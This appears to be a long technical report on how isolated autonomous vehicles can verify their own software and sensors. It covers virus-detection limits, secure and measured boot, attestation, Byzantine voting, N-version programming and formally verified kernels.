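Cohen also asked whether a program could identify every malicious program by examining it. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D, which always gives the right answer. An adversary can then write a program P that works as follows:

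- P runs D on P itself.
- If D reports that P is a virus, P does nothing.
- If D reports that P is not a virus, P infects another program.

D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector can exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Cohen extended the proof to detectors that watch what a program does. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list detecting trigger-based behaviour among the undecidable problems they review, so no program can find every backdoor either.

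This result rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program, as Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. A detector could still be right nearly always, and its designer could choose whether its mistakes were false alarms or missed viruses. Cohen himself noted that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, though no scheme is safe from evasion by every virus. Evans adds that a computer can also confine a suspicious program without first determining whether it is malicious, for example by letting it change only a temporary copy of the files.

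The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in theory a detector could simulate a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Cohen's theorem has limited relevance to a vehicle, mainly because it concerns the problem of judging unfamiliar programs, which an office computer faces when it receives software from strangers. A drone runs a list of programs that its operators fixed before launch, so its computer only has to check that the programs aboard are the ones on the list. Comparing two files always finishes and gives the right answer. A drone can therefore check itself this way despite the theorem, though an intruder might defeat the check by changing the program that makes the comparison.

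### Malware that needs no link

Cohen concluded that isolation was the only policy that provably stopped a virus from spreading. But malicious software already on the system may not need further instructions.

*An Attack on an Integrated Navigation System* (Lund, Hareide and Jøsok, 2018) describes a demonstration attack on a ship at sea off Bergen in August 2017, carried out with the cooperation of the Royal Norwegian Navy. The ship's navigation network had no internet connection. The team installed malware on a bridge computer that shows the ship's position on an electronic chart. When the ship entered an area chosen in advance, the malware began adding a growing error to the satellite positions that reached the chart. In one run the error grew by about 0.8 metres north and 0.4 metres east each second, which would put the ship more than 500 metres from its charted position after ten minutes.

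The satellite signals were genuine and the receiver calculated the right position, but the malware then changed that position, so the crew would have seen what looked like satellite spoofing. Signed messages from Galileo would not have helped, because the change came after the receiver's calculation. A neighbouring computer without the malware still showed the true track, so comparing the two screens would have exposed the error.

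The team called its attack crude and said it depended partly on poor security. The team also had advantages that a real attacker would have to obtain secretly, such as technical documents, a copy of the chart software and a visit to an identical vessel. The tests show that malware can activate at the right time without a communications link, but not how easily an outsider could get it aboard.

Longo, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking (and Defending) the Maritime Radar System*, studied malware for a ship's radar. They assumed that the network was physically separate from the internet and that the attacker had installed the malware during maintenance or through a supplier. Because nobody could guide the malware afterwards, they required it to act alone, to rely only on equipment that international rules make standard, and to alter the radar picture realistically enough that the crew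 wouldn't notice. Their simulations showed that such attacks were feasible and hard to detect. Isolation still makes the attacker's job harder, because the attacker has to program every decision in advance and can't correct a mistake.

### Starting from a root of trust

Engineers try to answer the argument against self-checking by putting one small component beyond the intruder's reach. This root of trust is usually a chip or a short program in memory that nobody can rewrite. It checks the first piece of software before that software runs, and each piece then checks the next. *Bootstrapping Trust in Modern Computers*, by Parno, McCune and Perrig, surveys ways to capture a computer's state securely, either to convince its user or to inform someone elsewhere. An isolated vehicle has neither person available, so it has to use the result automatically.

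The checks rely on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one character of the file produces a very different number, and with a secure hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same number. The maker signs the hash with a private key, and the vehicle verifies the signature with the matching public key. The vehicle never needs the private key, so an intruder cannot steal it from the vehicle.

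In secure boot, the computer runs each piece of software only if it passes this check. *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, 1997) described an early version called AEGIS, which also included a way to repair software that failed the check. Repair matters for an isolated vehicle because a submarine drone that won't start is lost.

Measured boot keeps a record and does not block anything. A security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), holds a register that starts at a fixed value. Before each piece of software runs, the computer sends its hash to the chip, which updates the register:

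new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece)

Here H is the hash function. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If the fourth program to start has been altered, the register contains its hash before its first instruction runs, and the program cannot remove that evidence without restarting the computer.

MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity* notes that the chip takes no action after recording these measurements. Operators can make it enforce a rule by sealing a secret key inside it, which the chip then releases only when the register has the right value. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* describes two forms of this rule. The operators can specify one exact value, or they can accept any value signed with a particular key. The signed form lets them approve new software later without resealing the secret.

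### One start-up, step by step

Suppose an underwater vehicle uses all three methods and restarts at sea after a power fault. Before each piece of software runs the next, it also sends the next piece's hash to the chip.

| Step | What happens | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The processor runs a short program from read-only memory | An intruder who changed only the stored files cannot have changed this program |
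| 2 | That program checks the maker's signature on the boot loader, which loads the operating system | A boot loader that the maker never signed |
| 3 | The boot loader checks the operating system | An operating system altered in storage |
| 4 | The operating system checks the navigation software, trained model and maps | A program, model or map altered after signing |
| 5 | The chip compares its register with the expected value and releases the mission key | A signed but unexpected combination, such as an old version with a known flaw |

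Each check has to happen before the software it covers starts. If the operating system checked itself after starting, an altered one could skip the check.

Step 5 covers a case that signature checks miss. An intruder might replace the navigation software with last year's version, which the maker signed but which has a flaw the maker has since fixed. The signature is valid, but the register has the wrong value, so the chip withholds the key and any files the operators encrypted with it remain unreadable.

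Sealing keeps the key from altered software whether or not the vehicle detects the compromise. However, an intruder who only wants to run the vehicle aground may not need the key.

Step 4 would not catch a map that already contained planted imagery when the operators signed it.

### What a correct start-up misses

The register describes the software as it was at startup. If the underwater vehicle runs for 60 days, the measurement is 60 days old by the end. An intruder who enters on day 10 through a flaw in a receiver's software can change a program in working memory without changing the register. The chip may then release sealed keys to the altered program, because the register still has the expected value. Restarting would remove an intruder that exists only in working memory, which is one reason to restore software periodically.

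A correct start-up also doesn't show that the genuine software is free of flaws. A signature proves that the maker approved a program, but the maker may have missed a flaw. If a tampered compiler like Thompson's had built the program, the maker would have signed the result. Similarly, a hash shows only that a trained model is the one the operators loaded, and that model may contain a backdoor. The maker has to remove flaws before signing, through inspection and mathematical proof.

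An adversary who captures the vehicle and takes it apart may be able to extract the keys from an ordinary TPM or interfere with the connections to the chip, because manufacturers design these chips to be cheap and to resist attacks by software. The adversary could also replace a sensor, which no hash of the software would reveal. Some military equipment has housings that erase the keys when somebody opens them. This protects the secrets, but the vehicle may then be unable to authenticate orders from its own side.

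### Why attestation needs an outside verifier

Attestation uses the same measurements to convince somebody else. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a service that lets a trusted verifier measure the software on an untrusted remote device. The verifier sends a request with a fresh random number. The device's protected component measures the software, combines the result with the random number and authenticates the answer with a secret key. The verifier compares the measurement with the expected value. The random number stops an intruder from reusing an answer the device gave when it was healthy.

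The protected component can produce an accurate measurement even in a compromised vehicle, but someone or something must still compare it with the correct value and act on the result. If the vehicle's main computer does this, an intruder can change the comparison or make the computer ignore the result, so the original argument applies again.

The verifier has to be outside the intruder's control, which usually means outside the vehicle. In sealing, however, the security chip aboard makes the comparison itself. It is a very limited verifier that can withhold a key but cannot steer the vehicle home. Designers could give a protected component more authority, such as control of the motors, but it would need much more information about the mission. The additional software would introduce more flaws and make the component harder to protect. Several computers aboard can also check one another, provided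 that one intruder cannot take over all of them.

The measurement itself must be trustworthy. Surminski, in a dissertation on attestation for embedded devices, asks how to get such a measurement from a fully compromised device. A design called SMART does this with small changes to the processor. As Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik summarise it in *ERASMUS* (2018), the measuring program is in read-only memory, nothing can interrupt it once it starts, and the processor lets only that program read the secret key. An intruder who controls everything else can stop the measurement from reaching the verifier but cannot forge it.

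### Checking with a stopwatch

Many older devices have no protected component. SWATT (2004) and Pioneer (2005), two methods by Seshadri and colleagues, were designed to check such devices by timing their responses. The verifier sends a random number that determines the order in which the device must read its memory. The device calculates a checksum from what it reads and must return it within a time limit.

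An intruder can calculate the right checksum from a clean copy of the original software, but the intruder's program must then redirect every read of the altered memory to that copy, which takes extra instructions. If a normal read takes 20 processor cycles and the redirection adds 2, the answer takes 10% longer. The method therefore works only if nobody can write a faster checksum program and the verifier has an exact figure for the speed of the device's processor.

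Carpent and colleagues write that the verifier must be a single network hop away, so that the messages' travel time is negligible or fixed. They add that the method relies on strong assumptions about the attacker and that engineers typically use it only for older devices. Underwater, the timing would be difficult even with a working link. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second, so an uncertainty of 15 metres in the vehicle's distance changes the round trip by 20 milliseconds. If the calculation takes 100 milliseconds without cheating and 110 with it, the verifier can't distinguish the extra 10 milliseconds from the uncertainty in travel time. A longer calculation would help, but the vehicle can do little else while it runs.

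Castelluccia and colleagues challenged the assumptions directly in *On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices* (2009). They showed that malicious code could hide in memory that the checksum did not cover, or compress the genuine program to make room for itself. Two of SWATT's designers published a rebuttal, and the two sides disagreed about whether careful design could close these gaps. The dispute shows how much the method depends on details that matter less when the system has a protected component.

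Isolation prevents one way of cheating, because a compromised device cannot use a faster computer to calculate the answer. It also removes the verifier, so timing the device's response is useful only before departure, after return, or when another computer aboard does the timing.

### Records for a later judge

ERASMUS keeps the outside verifier but lets it arrive late. Carpent and colleagues designed it for unattended devices, which measure themselves on a schedule and store the results until somebody collects them. Each record has three parts:

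M = (t, H(memory), MAC)

Here t is the time, H(memory) is a hash of the device's memory, and MAC is a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from the time, the hash and a secret key. Only the protected measuring program can use the key. An intruder who changes a record cannot make a valid tag for it, so the device can keep the records in ordinary memory. The intruder can delete records, but the verifier has the measurement schedule and will detect the gap.

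On a 60-day mission with hourly measurements, an underwater vehicle would make 1,440 records. Each record would take 8 bytes for the time and 32 each for the hash and the tag, or about 104 kilobytes in total, so storage is not a serious constraint. When the vehicle returns, the operators can work out to within an hour when its software changed, and which data it collected before the change.

An ordinary attestation after the mission would miss malware that had erased itself during the return trip. ERASMUS detects such malware if it was present during any measurement. An infection that lasts 15 minutes and begins at a random moment has a 25% chance of overlapping an hourly measurement. An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid detection by arriving just after one measurement and leaving before the next. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, which the device generates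 from its secret key and hides from the rest of its software.

The clock needs protection too. An intruder who could set it back could delete the record of an infection, leave, and let the device make a clean record for the same time. ERASMUS requires a clock that software can read but not change.

The method works best for programs and maps, which should stay the same throughout a mission. Working data, such as the estimated position, change constantly, so the verifier has no expected hash to compare them with. An intruder who changed only a number in the working data might leave no recognisable trace.

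ERASMUS was not intended to make the vehicle safer during the mission. It may be good enough to learn after a survey vehicle returns that half its data are suspect, but the same discovery after a weapon has fired explains the mistake too late to prevent it.

### Regaining a secret

An intruder who leaves may take copies of the vehicle's keys. The intruder could then still read the vehicle's messages or impersonate it, even if its software is sound again. POSH (2008), a scheme by Di Pietro, Ma and colleagues for networks of unattended sensors, addresses this problem.

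A device can protect its past by regularly replacing its key K with a hash of that key:

new K = H(K)

An adversary who steals today's key can calculate tomorrow's the same way the device does, but cannot calculate yesterday's because reversing the hash is infeasible. The device cannot regain secrecy by calculation alone, however complicated the formula, because an adversary who knows every input can compute the same result.

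It needs a number that the adversary doesn't know. In POSH, neighbouring sensors send random contributions, and the device mixes them into its key:

new K = H(K, r₁, r₂, …)

The new key is secret if at least one contribution to it is unknown to the adversary. POSH assumes that the adversary can control only a limited number of sensors at a time, so some neighbours will usually be healthy, but an isolated vehicle has no neighbours to supply a contribution.

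The impossibility applies to a device whose "random" numbers come from a formula, because the intruder can copy the formula's internal state along with the key. A vehicle with a physical source of randomness, such as electrical noise in a circuit, can generate a new secret key on its own once the intruder has left. But unless a key in protected hardware survived the intrusion, the vehicle can't easily convince its operators that the new key is genuine, because it would have to authenticate it with the old key, which the intruder also has.

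### Watching the vehicle's internal network

Hashes detect changes to software. A vehicle can also check the messages between its components for strange behaviour. An article from CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre for cybersecurity, proposes a "Cyber Warning Receiver" for aircraft and other military platforms. It would monitor the internal networks that connect computers, sensors and controls. Most of these networks have no authentication or encryption, so a compromised component can imitate another.

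The monitor would look at several features of the traffic:

- **Electrical signals.** Two components that transmit at once may disturb the voltage.
- **Addresses and formats.** A message may come from an address that should not exist.
- **Timing.** A message may arrive outside its schedule or in the wrong order.
- **Content.** A value may change faster than is physically possible, or two values that normally move together may separate.

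Content is the hardest to check, because a platform may have dozens of devices and hundreds of message types. The article suggests using machine learning to find normal patterns in recordings from trials and earlier missions. The ship-radar study by Longo and colleagues also included a network monitor, which worked in simulation and required no changes to the ship's existing equipment.

An intruder on the navigation computer would find it harder to alter a separate monitor that only receives data than a check running on that computer. But like a residual detector, the monitor may miss an intruder who keeps every value within its normal range. Cohen pointed out in 1987 that a virus can work within any threshold its author knows.

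An anomaly may also have an innocent cause. The CSIAC article proposes combining observations to estimate whether the most likely cause is a fault, an unfamiliar operating mode or an attack. This is difficult when attacks are rare. Suppose that intruders attack one mission in 1,000, that the monitor detects every attack, and that it gives a false alarm on one mission in 100. Over 1,000 missions it will raise about 11 alarms, and about 10 of them will be false.

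A crew or an operator can investigate each alarm, though too many alarms may lead them to switch the monitor off. An isolated vehicle can only record the event for later or respond automatically. The article warns that attackers could trick an automatic defence into responding inappropriately. For example, if the vehicle shuts down its navigation computer at every alarm, an intruder in a minor component could disable the vehicle by sending a few strange messages. The designers would have to ensure that the response never does more harm than the attack it is meant to stop.

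### Keys that age during a deployment

Secure boot, signed updates and authenticated commands assume that nobody can forge the maker's or the operators' signatures. That assumption can fail while a vehicle is away. RSA, a widely used signature system, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Anyone who factors the number in a public key can calculate the private key.

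Progress in factoring is uneven. The public record for the RSA challenge numbers stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key in an ordinary cipher.

The usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring numbers of this size, implies that a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 80 times as much work to factor as an 862-bit one. That leaves 1,024-bit keys little margin against an adversary with far more computers. A 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one, so breaking 2,048-bit keys with this method remains far from feasible.

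An adversary may be able to forge a signature without factoring the key. Schneier (2026) discussed an attack that forges 1,024-bit RSA signatures without recovering the private key. It took 1,380 core-years of computing over about five months, and it works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that most systems add. A single forged signature can be enough for an intrusion if it makes the vehicle accept a malicious update.

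None of this information could reach a vehicle that left in August 2026 with a 1,024-bit key. A forged signature passes the same calculation as a genuine one, so the vehicle cannot detect the forgery by checking more carefully. The risk is greatest for keys that authenticate radio commands, because an adversary can exploit those from a distance. To exploit the key that checks the boot loader, the adversary also needs a way to replace the stored software. But that key is often in memory that nobody can rewrite, so it may never be replaced, even if the vehicle returns to port.

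Equipment that stays in service for decades also has to allow for quantum computers, which could factor large numbers much faster than ordinary computers. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that researchers estimated in 2012 that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and in 2019 that it would take 20 million. The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025) reports an estimate of less than one million qubits running for under a week. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* explains that today's machines are still too small and error-prone to do this, but that elliptic-curve signatures, a common alternative to RSA, may also be at risk sooner than many scientists had predicted.

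Designers can use longer keys, or newer signature methods that should resist quantum computers. They can also require two signatures of different kinds, so that an adversary has to break both. Hash functions can also become less secure over time. Researchers can now make two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, which older security chips used, so a maker could sign a harmless file and unknowingly approve a malicious one.

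A vehicle could also carry an expiry date for each key and stop accepting that key's signatures afterwards. The date would have to be set before departure, based on a guess about how quickly codebreaking will advance. A date set too late would let the vehicle accept forged orders, and one set too early would make it reject a genuine order to come home.

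## Redundant sensors and computers in place of other platforms

An isolated vehicle has no other vehicle to check its results, but it can carry several computers and sensors and compare their outputs. Aircraft and spacecraft have done this for decades to cope with broken parts. It also works against an adversary, as long as no single attack can affect most of the parts.

### Majority voting

Apart from using circuits that are reliable in themselves, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), knew only one way to build a reliable computer system, which was to have several processors calculate the same result and take a majority vote. Suppose each of three computers has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, and the failures are independent. The vote can go wrong only if at least two fail:

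3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The risk falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400.

Voting works only if the sound computers start from the same input. A faulty altimeter might send 100 metres to one computer and 140 to another, and two sound computers would then produce different results. Connecting both to the same wire does not solve this, because one may read a weak signal as a 0 and the other as a 1. The computers therefore have to exchange the values they received. If an adversary controls one computer, that computer can send different false reports to the others. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after the paper "The Byzantine Generals Problem", which describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.

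### Why three computers are not enough

Lamport and colleagues set two requirements. All non-faulty computers must use the same value, and if the sender is non-faulty, that value must be the one it sent.

Suppose computer A reads an obstacle sensor and sends either "turn" or "straight on" to computers B and C, which then exchange what they received. The adversary controls one of the three computers.

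- If the adversary controls C, A sends "turn" to both, but C reports to B that it received "straight on".
- If the adversary controls A, A sends "turn" to B and "straight on" to C, and C accurately reports "straight on" to B.

B receives the same messages in both cases. It has to use "turn" when A is sound, so it also uses "turn" when A is compromised. By the same reasoning, C has to use whatever A sends it directly, which is "straight on" when A is compromised. B and C then act on different values, even though both are sound. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one are often wrong, and refer to an earlier paper for a rigorous proof.

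A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. A sends its value to B, C and D, each passes what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If the adversary controls D, B has "turn" from both A and C and an arbitrary value from D, so B uses "turn", and so does C. If the adversary controls A, A can send three different values, but B, C and D pass them on accurately, so all three end up with the same set. If the set has no majority, they use a default that the designers chose, such as slowing down.

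Tolerating f compromised computers generally takes at least 3f + 1 computers in total, so tolerating two takes seven. If six computers could tolerate two compromised ones, three computers could tolerate one by each simulating two of the six, but three computers cannot tolerate one. The exchange takes f + 1 rounds of messages. To exchange a single value, four computers send 9 messages and seven send 156.

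Unforgeable signatures reduce the number of computers needed. If A signs "turn" for B and "straight on" for C, B and C can exchange the signed messages, which prove that A sent contradictory values, and both use the default. If the adversary controls C instead, it cannot produce a "straight on" with A's signature. Three computers can therefore tolerate one compromised computer. The sound computers can agree on an input however many others the adversary controls, but they still need a majority to win a vote on the output, so tolerating f compromised computers takes 2f + 1 in total. Each computer needs its own secret key, which the others cannot access, and has to number its messages so that an intruder cannot pass off an old one as new.

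Redundant computers can agree on an input that is wrong. If the only altimeter reads 40 metres too high, all the computers will agree on the wrong altitude. The system therefore also needs redundant sensors, as many as the sensor-counting theorems require.

### When one cause affects several parts

These theorems assume a value for f. If four computers run the same program, an adversary who finds a way into one can probably use it on the other three, so a system designed to tolerate one intrusion could have four. A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several redundant parts fail at once. Prokop (2024), NASA's technical fellow for software, notes that many spacecraft replicate their hardware but run the same software on every copy.

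A shared cause of failure can dominate the risk even when it is rare. In the example with three computers, suppose that a tenth of each computer's 1% risk comes from something that disables all three. The chance of losing the vote then rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Adding two more computers of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable them too.

An Airbus A320 accident in 2008 involved a common-mode failure with no adversary. The aircraft had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which its computers used to prevent a stall. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigators BEA, two of the sensors stopped moving in level flight and stayed stuck until the end of the flight. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that somebody had rinsed the aircraft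 without properly shielding the sensors, and that water entered at least two of them and later froze. According to Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, they stuck at almost the same angle, 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. They could therefore outvote the third sensor even if it still worked. The crew, who did not know about the ice, lost control while testing the stall protection at low altitude, and all seven people aboard died.

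### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separately written versions of the same software may still share flaws. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program without discussing it. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

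The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to a calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, several students testing whether three points lie on a straight line checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that people working separately get the same parts wrong.

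Knight and Leveson limited their claim to this one small program and did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Some proponents of the method objected anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accused these critics of misstating what the experiment had done.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains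 them.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program total. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. The worst group failed 419 times, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct third.

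Both experiments chose their test cases at random, but an adversary can choose the ones that do the most harm. An input that makes eight programs fail is harmless if it turns up by chance twice in a million cases, but not if an adversary can find it and produce the radar echoes that create it.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments also cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. Checking a limit of one failure in a billion hours, for example, would take more than 100,000 years on a single machine.

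### Diversity and its cost

Designers can make shared flaws less likely by choosing parts that differ. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, the Orion spacecraft, which NASA built to carry astronauts to the Moon, has four main flight computers and a backup computer of a different type with independently developed software. Hodson explains in *There's A Traitor Among Us* that Orion's main computers are self-checking pairs, while the rocket that launches it uses voting.

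In a self-checking pair, two processors do the same calculation, and the computer stops all output if their results differ. The other computers can handle a silent computer more easily than one that sends false output. An Orion computer that falls silent resets, gets the spacecraft's current position from the others and rejoins them within 22 seconds. Self-checking works well against radiation, which seldom causes the same error in both processors. It would not stop an intruder who installed the same malicious program on both, because the results would match. The backup takes over when all the main computers fail, so an intruder who kept them running normally might never trigger it.

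Redundant sensors can measure the same quantity using different physical principles. Orion uses satellite navigation to measure its altitude during re-entry and has a barometric altimeter as a backup for releasing the parachutes. The altimeter relies on air pressure, which a false satellite signal does not change.

Buying from several suppliers helps only if their products differ internally, because two brands of receiver may contain the same chip or software library. Different parts can also depend on something they share. A NASA handbook gives the example of varied backup systems whose power cables all run through one conduit, so cutting the conduit disables them all.

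Using different computer designs makes an intruder more likely to get into at least one computer but can reduce the chance that it gets into most of them. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of breaking into any one design. If three computers share a design, the intruder has a 10% chance of taking over all three. If they have different designs and the chances are independent, the intruder has a 27% chance of getting into at least one but only a 2.8% chance of getting into at least two. If the designs share some flaws, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, the chance of losing at least two will be higher than 2.8%.

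The extra computers also need energy. On a 60-day mission, a computer that draws 10 watts uses 14.4 kilowatt-hours, or about 72 kilograms of battery at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Four such computers need nearly 290 kilograms of battery, which a large underwater vehicle might carry but a small one could not. Knight and Leveson expected that most projects would duplicate only the functions whose failure could do the most damage.

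Different programs also round numbers differently, so the vote has to allow small differences, and an adversary can hide an error within that allowance. Every version needs its own testing and patches too.

Two versions of a program may be enough if the vehicle can safely stop using their output. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's flap controls, which disconnect if the outputs of two separately written programs differ for too long. The crew can land without the flap controls. A drone cannot disconnect its flight controls like this, so it must be able to determine which program is right.

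### What another vehicle adds

A vehicle observes from one place, however diverse its sensors and computers are. Another vehicle a kilometre away may be out of range of a false signal or able to see the back of a decoy, and an adversary who captures one vehicle has not necessarily captured the other.

*SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) simulated drones that check their satellite positions against the distances between them, which they measure by radio. A leader drone compares these distances with the positions the drones report. If one drone's position conflicts with most of the others, the leader recalculates it from the drones that agree. When just over half of the drones' positions were true, the average error fell from about 19 metres to 0.28 metres as the swarms grew from 3 drones to 17. Small swarms did worse partly because a drone with only two honest neighbours has too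 few distances to determine its position.

A spoofer with a single antenna makes every receiver in range calculate the same position. Drones 200 metres apart can easily detect this. It is much harder to detect with two antennas 30 centimetres apart on one drone, because ordinary position errors are larger than the gap. But if the adversary could send each drone its own signal and shift all the reported positions by the same amount, the distances between them would still match the real ones and the swarm would not detect the spoofing.

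Dev and colleagues assume that no drone's computer or communications have been compromised, so their method covers deception but not intrusion. An intruder who controlled the leader could send every drone a false position. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) also relies on the drones being uncompromised. Each drone reports its own health, and the swarm gives a damaged drone an easier task or removes one that stops communicating. A compromised drone could keep reporting that it was healthy.

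*Swarm Oracle* (2025) tests robots that send false reports. The robots vote on which coloured landmarks are valuable, and up to four attackers vote for the wrong ones, refuse to vote, or do both. All the attackers in a test follow the same plan, because collusion gives them the best chance. Refusing to vote can prevent the group from reaching any decision.

A fleet usually has less software diversity than a single carefully designed vehicle. Armed forces could put different code in different weapons so that one flaw would not affect them all, but Vignard warns that this makes it harder for the weapons to work together and may cause unexpected behaviour when they interact.

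The table compares one vehicle that carries three different computers with a group of three vehicles that run identical software.

| Problem | One vehicle, three different computers | Three vehicles, identical software |
|---|---|---|
| One computer breaks | The other two outvote it | The other two vehicles outvote it |
| An adversary finds a flaw in one program | The other two programs may not have it | All three vehicles have it |
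| A false signal covers a small area | It reaches every sensor of that type | It may miss the other two vehicles |
| An adversary captures a vehicle | All three computers are lost | The other two vehicles remain |
| An adversary jams the radio | The computers still communicate by wire | The vehicles can no longer vote |

The wiring also matters for Byzantine agreement. Lamport and colleagues assume that each computer can identify the sender of a message and detect a missing message within a fixed time. Fixed wiring and synchronised clocks can make this possible inside a hull. The slow, intermittent links between underwater vehicles make both tasks much harder.

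### When a vehicle can do without a peer

Redundant sensors and computers on board can replace checks against another vehicle if no single attack can corrupt enough of them to control the vote. Designers have to give a physical or technical reason why each possible attack would fall short, since random tests cannot establish this. They also have to consider what happens before launch. If technicians load all the computers from one laptop, an intruder on that laptop can reach every computer, however different their programs are.

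The result of the vote also has to reach the motors. If it passes through one ordinary computer, an intruder on that computer can replace it. Some aircraft avoid this by having several actuators push on the same control surface, so that two working ones overpower a faulty one. A small drone usually has one controller for each motor, so the designers would have to build the vote into that controller and protect it like a root of trust.

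Finally, the vehicle must be able to make the observations it needs from its own position. An underwater vehicle can check its depth with both a pressure gauge and a sonar echo from the surface, without a second vehicle. But if it meets a dummy ship that is convincing only from the front, and it is in front of the ship, all its cameras show only the front. It can move round to the side if it has time, but a missile seconds from impact is too close to do this.

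## What can be proved or inspected before launch

While an isolated vehicle is still in port, its designers can read its source code, compare its files with originals on another machine and spend months investigating one suspicious result. Once it is at sea, it can run only the checks its own computer and battery can support, and nobody can send it a patch.

In *Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021), Siil points out that underwater vehicles have to cope with faulty software, malicious software and poorly understood machine learning without a human operator. Siil recommends testing from early in development and presents a simulator for trying out faults and attacks cheaply.

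A test covers only the inputs that somebody tries, so it can miss the one input an adversary needs to make the software misbehave. A command just 64 bits long has about 18 billion billion possible values, and a computer that tried a million of them every second would need more than 500,000 years to finish.

### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that software meets a written specification. Suppose a drone's radio software copies each incoming message into a space of 256 bytes. A longer message would overwrite the neighbouring memory, and intruders often use such overflows to run their own code. If the software rejects every message longer than 256 bytes before copying, every message it copies must fit. This argument holds for every possible message and doesn't depend on testing any of them. Proofs about real software can run to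 hundreds of thousands of lines, so engineers use a program called a proof checker to confirm each step.

The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can do). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that seL4's developers proved that its 10,000 lines of C code can do only what its specification allows. They also proved that, in a suitably configured system, no program can change or read another's data without permission, or gain more permissions than the designers gave it.

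A further proof, for one family of processors, shows that seL4's machine code matches its C code. The proof would fail if a tampered compiler like Thompson's had added instructions that are not in the source. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, note that users of seL4 therefore no longer have to trust the compiler.

A kernel of this kind weakens the argument against self-checking, because that argument assumed an intruder who controls all the software. An intruder who breaks into the camera program cannot alter an integrity checker that the kernel keeps separate. Secure boot must still ensure that the vehicle starts the proved kernel, not a substitute.

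### The HACMS trials

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested this approach on real vehicles. It aimed to build systems that are functionally correct and satisfy appropriate safety and security properties, according to DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*. The programme had three 18-month phases. Its two aircraft were a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots.

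DARPA hired a "red team" of professional testers to attack the vehicles before and after the changes. The table combines accounts by Klein and colleagues, who worked on seL4, and Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme.

| Test | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Six weeks, with all documents and source code | They took over the quadcopter in flight and could have crashed or diverted the Little Bird |
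| Quadcopter after Phase 1 | Six weeks, documents and source code, but no physical access | They could not break in |
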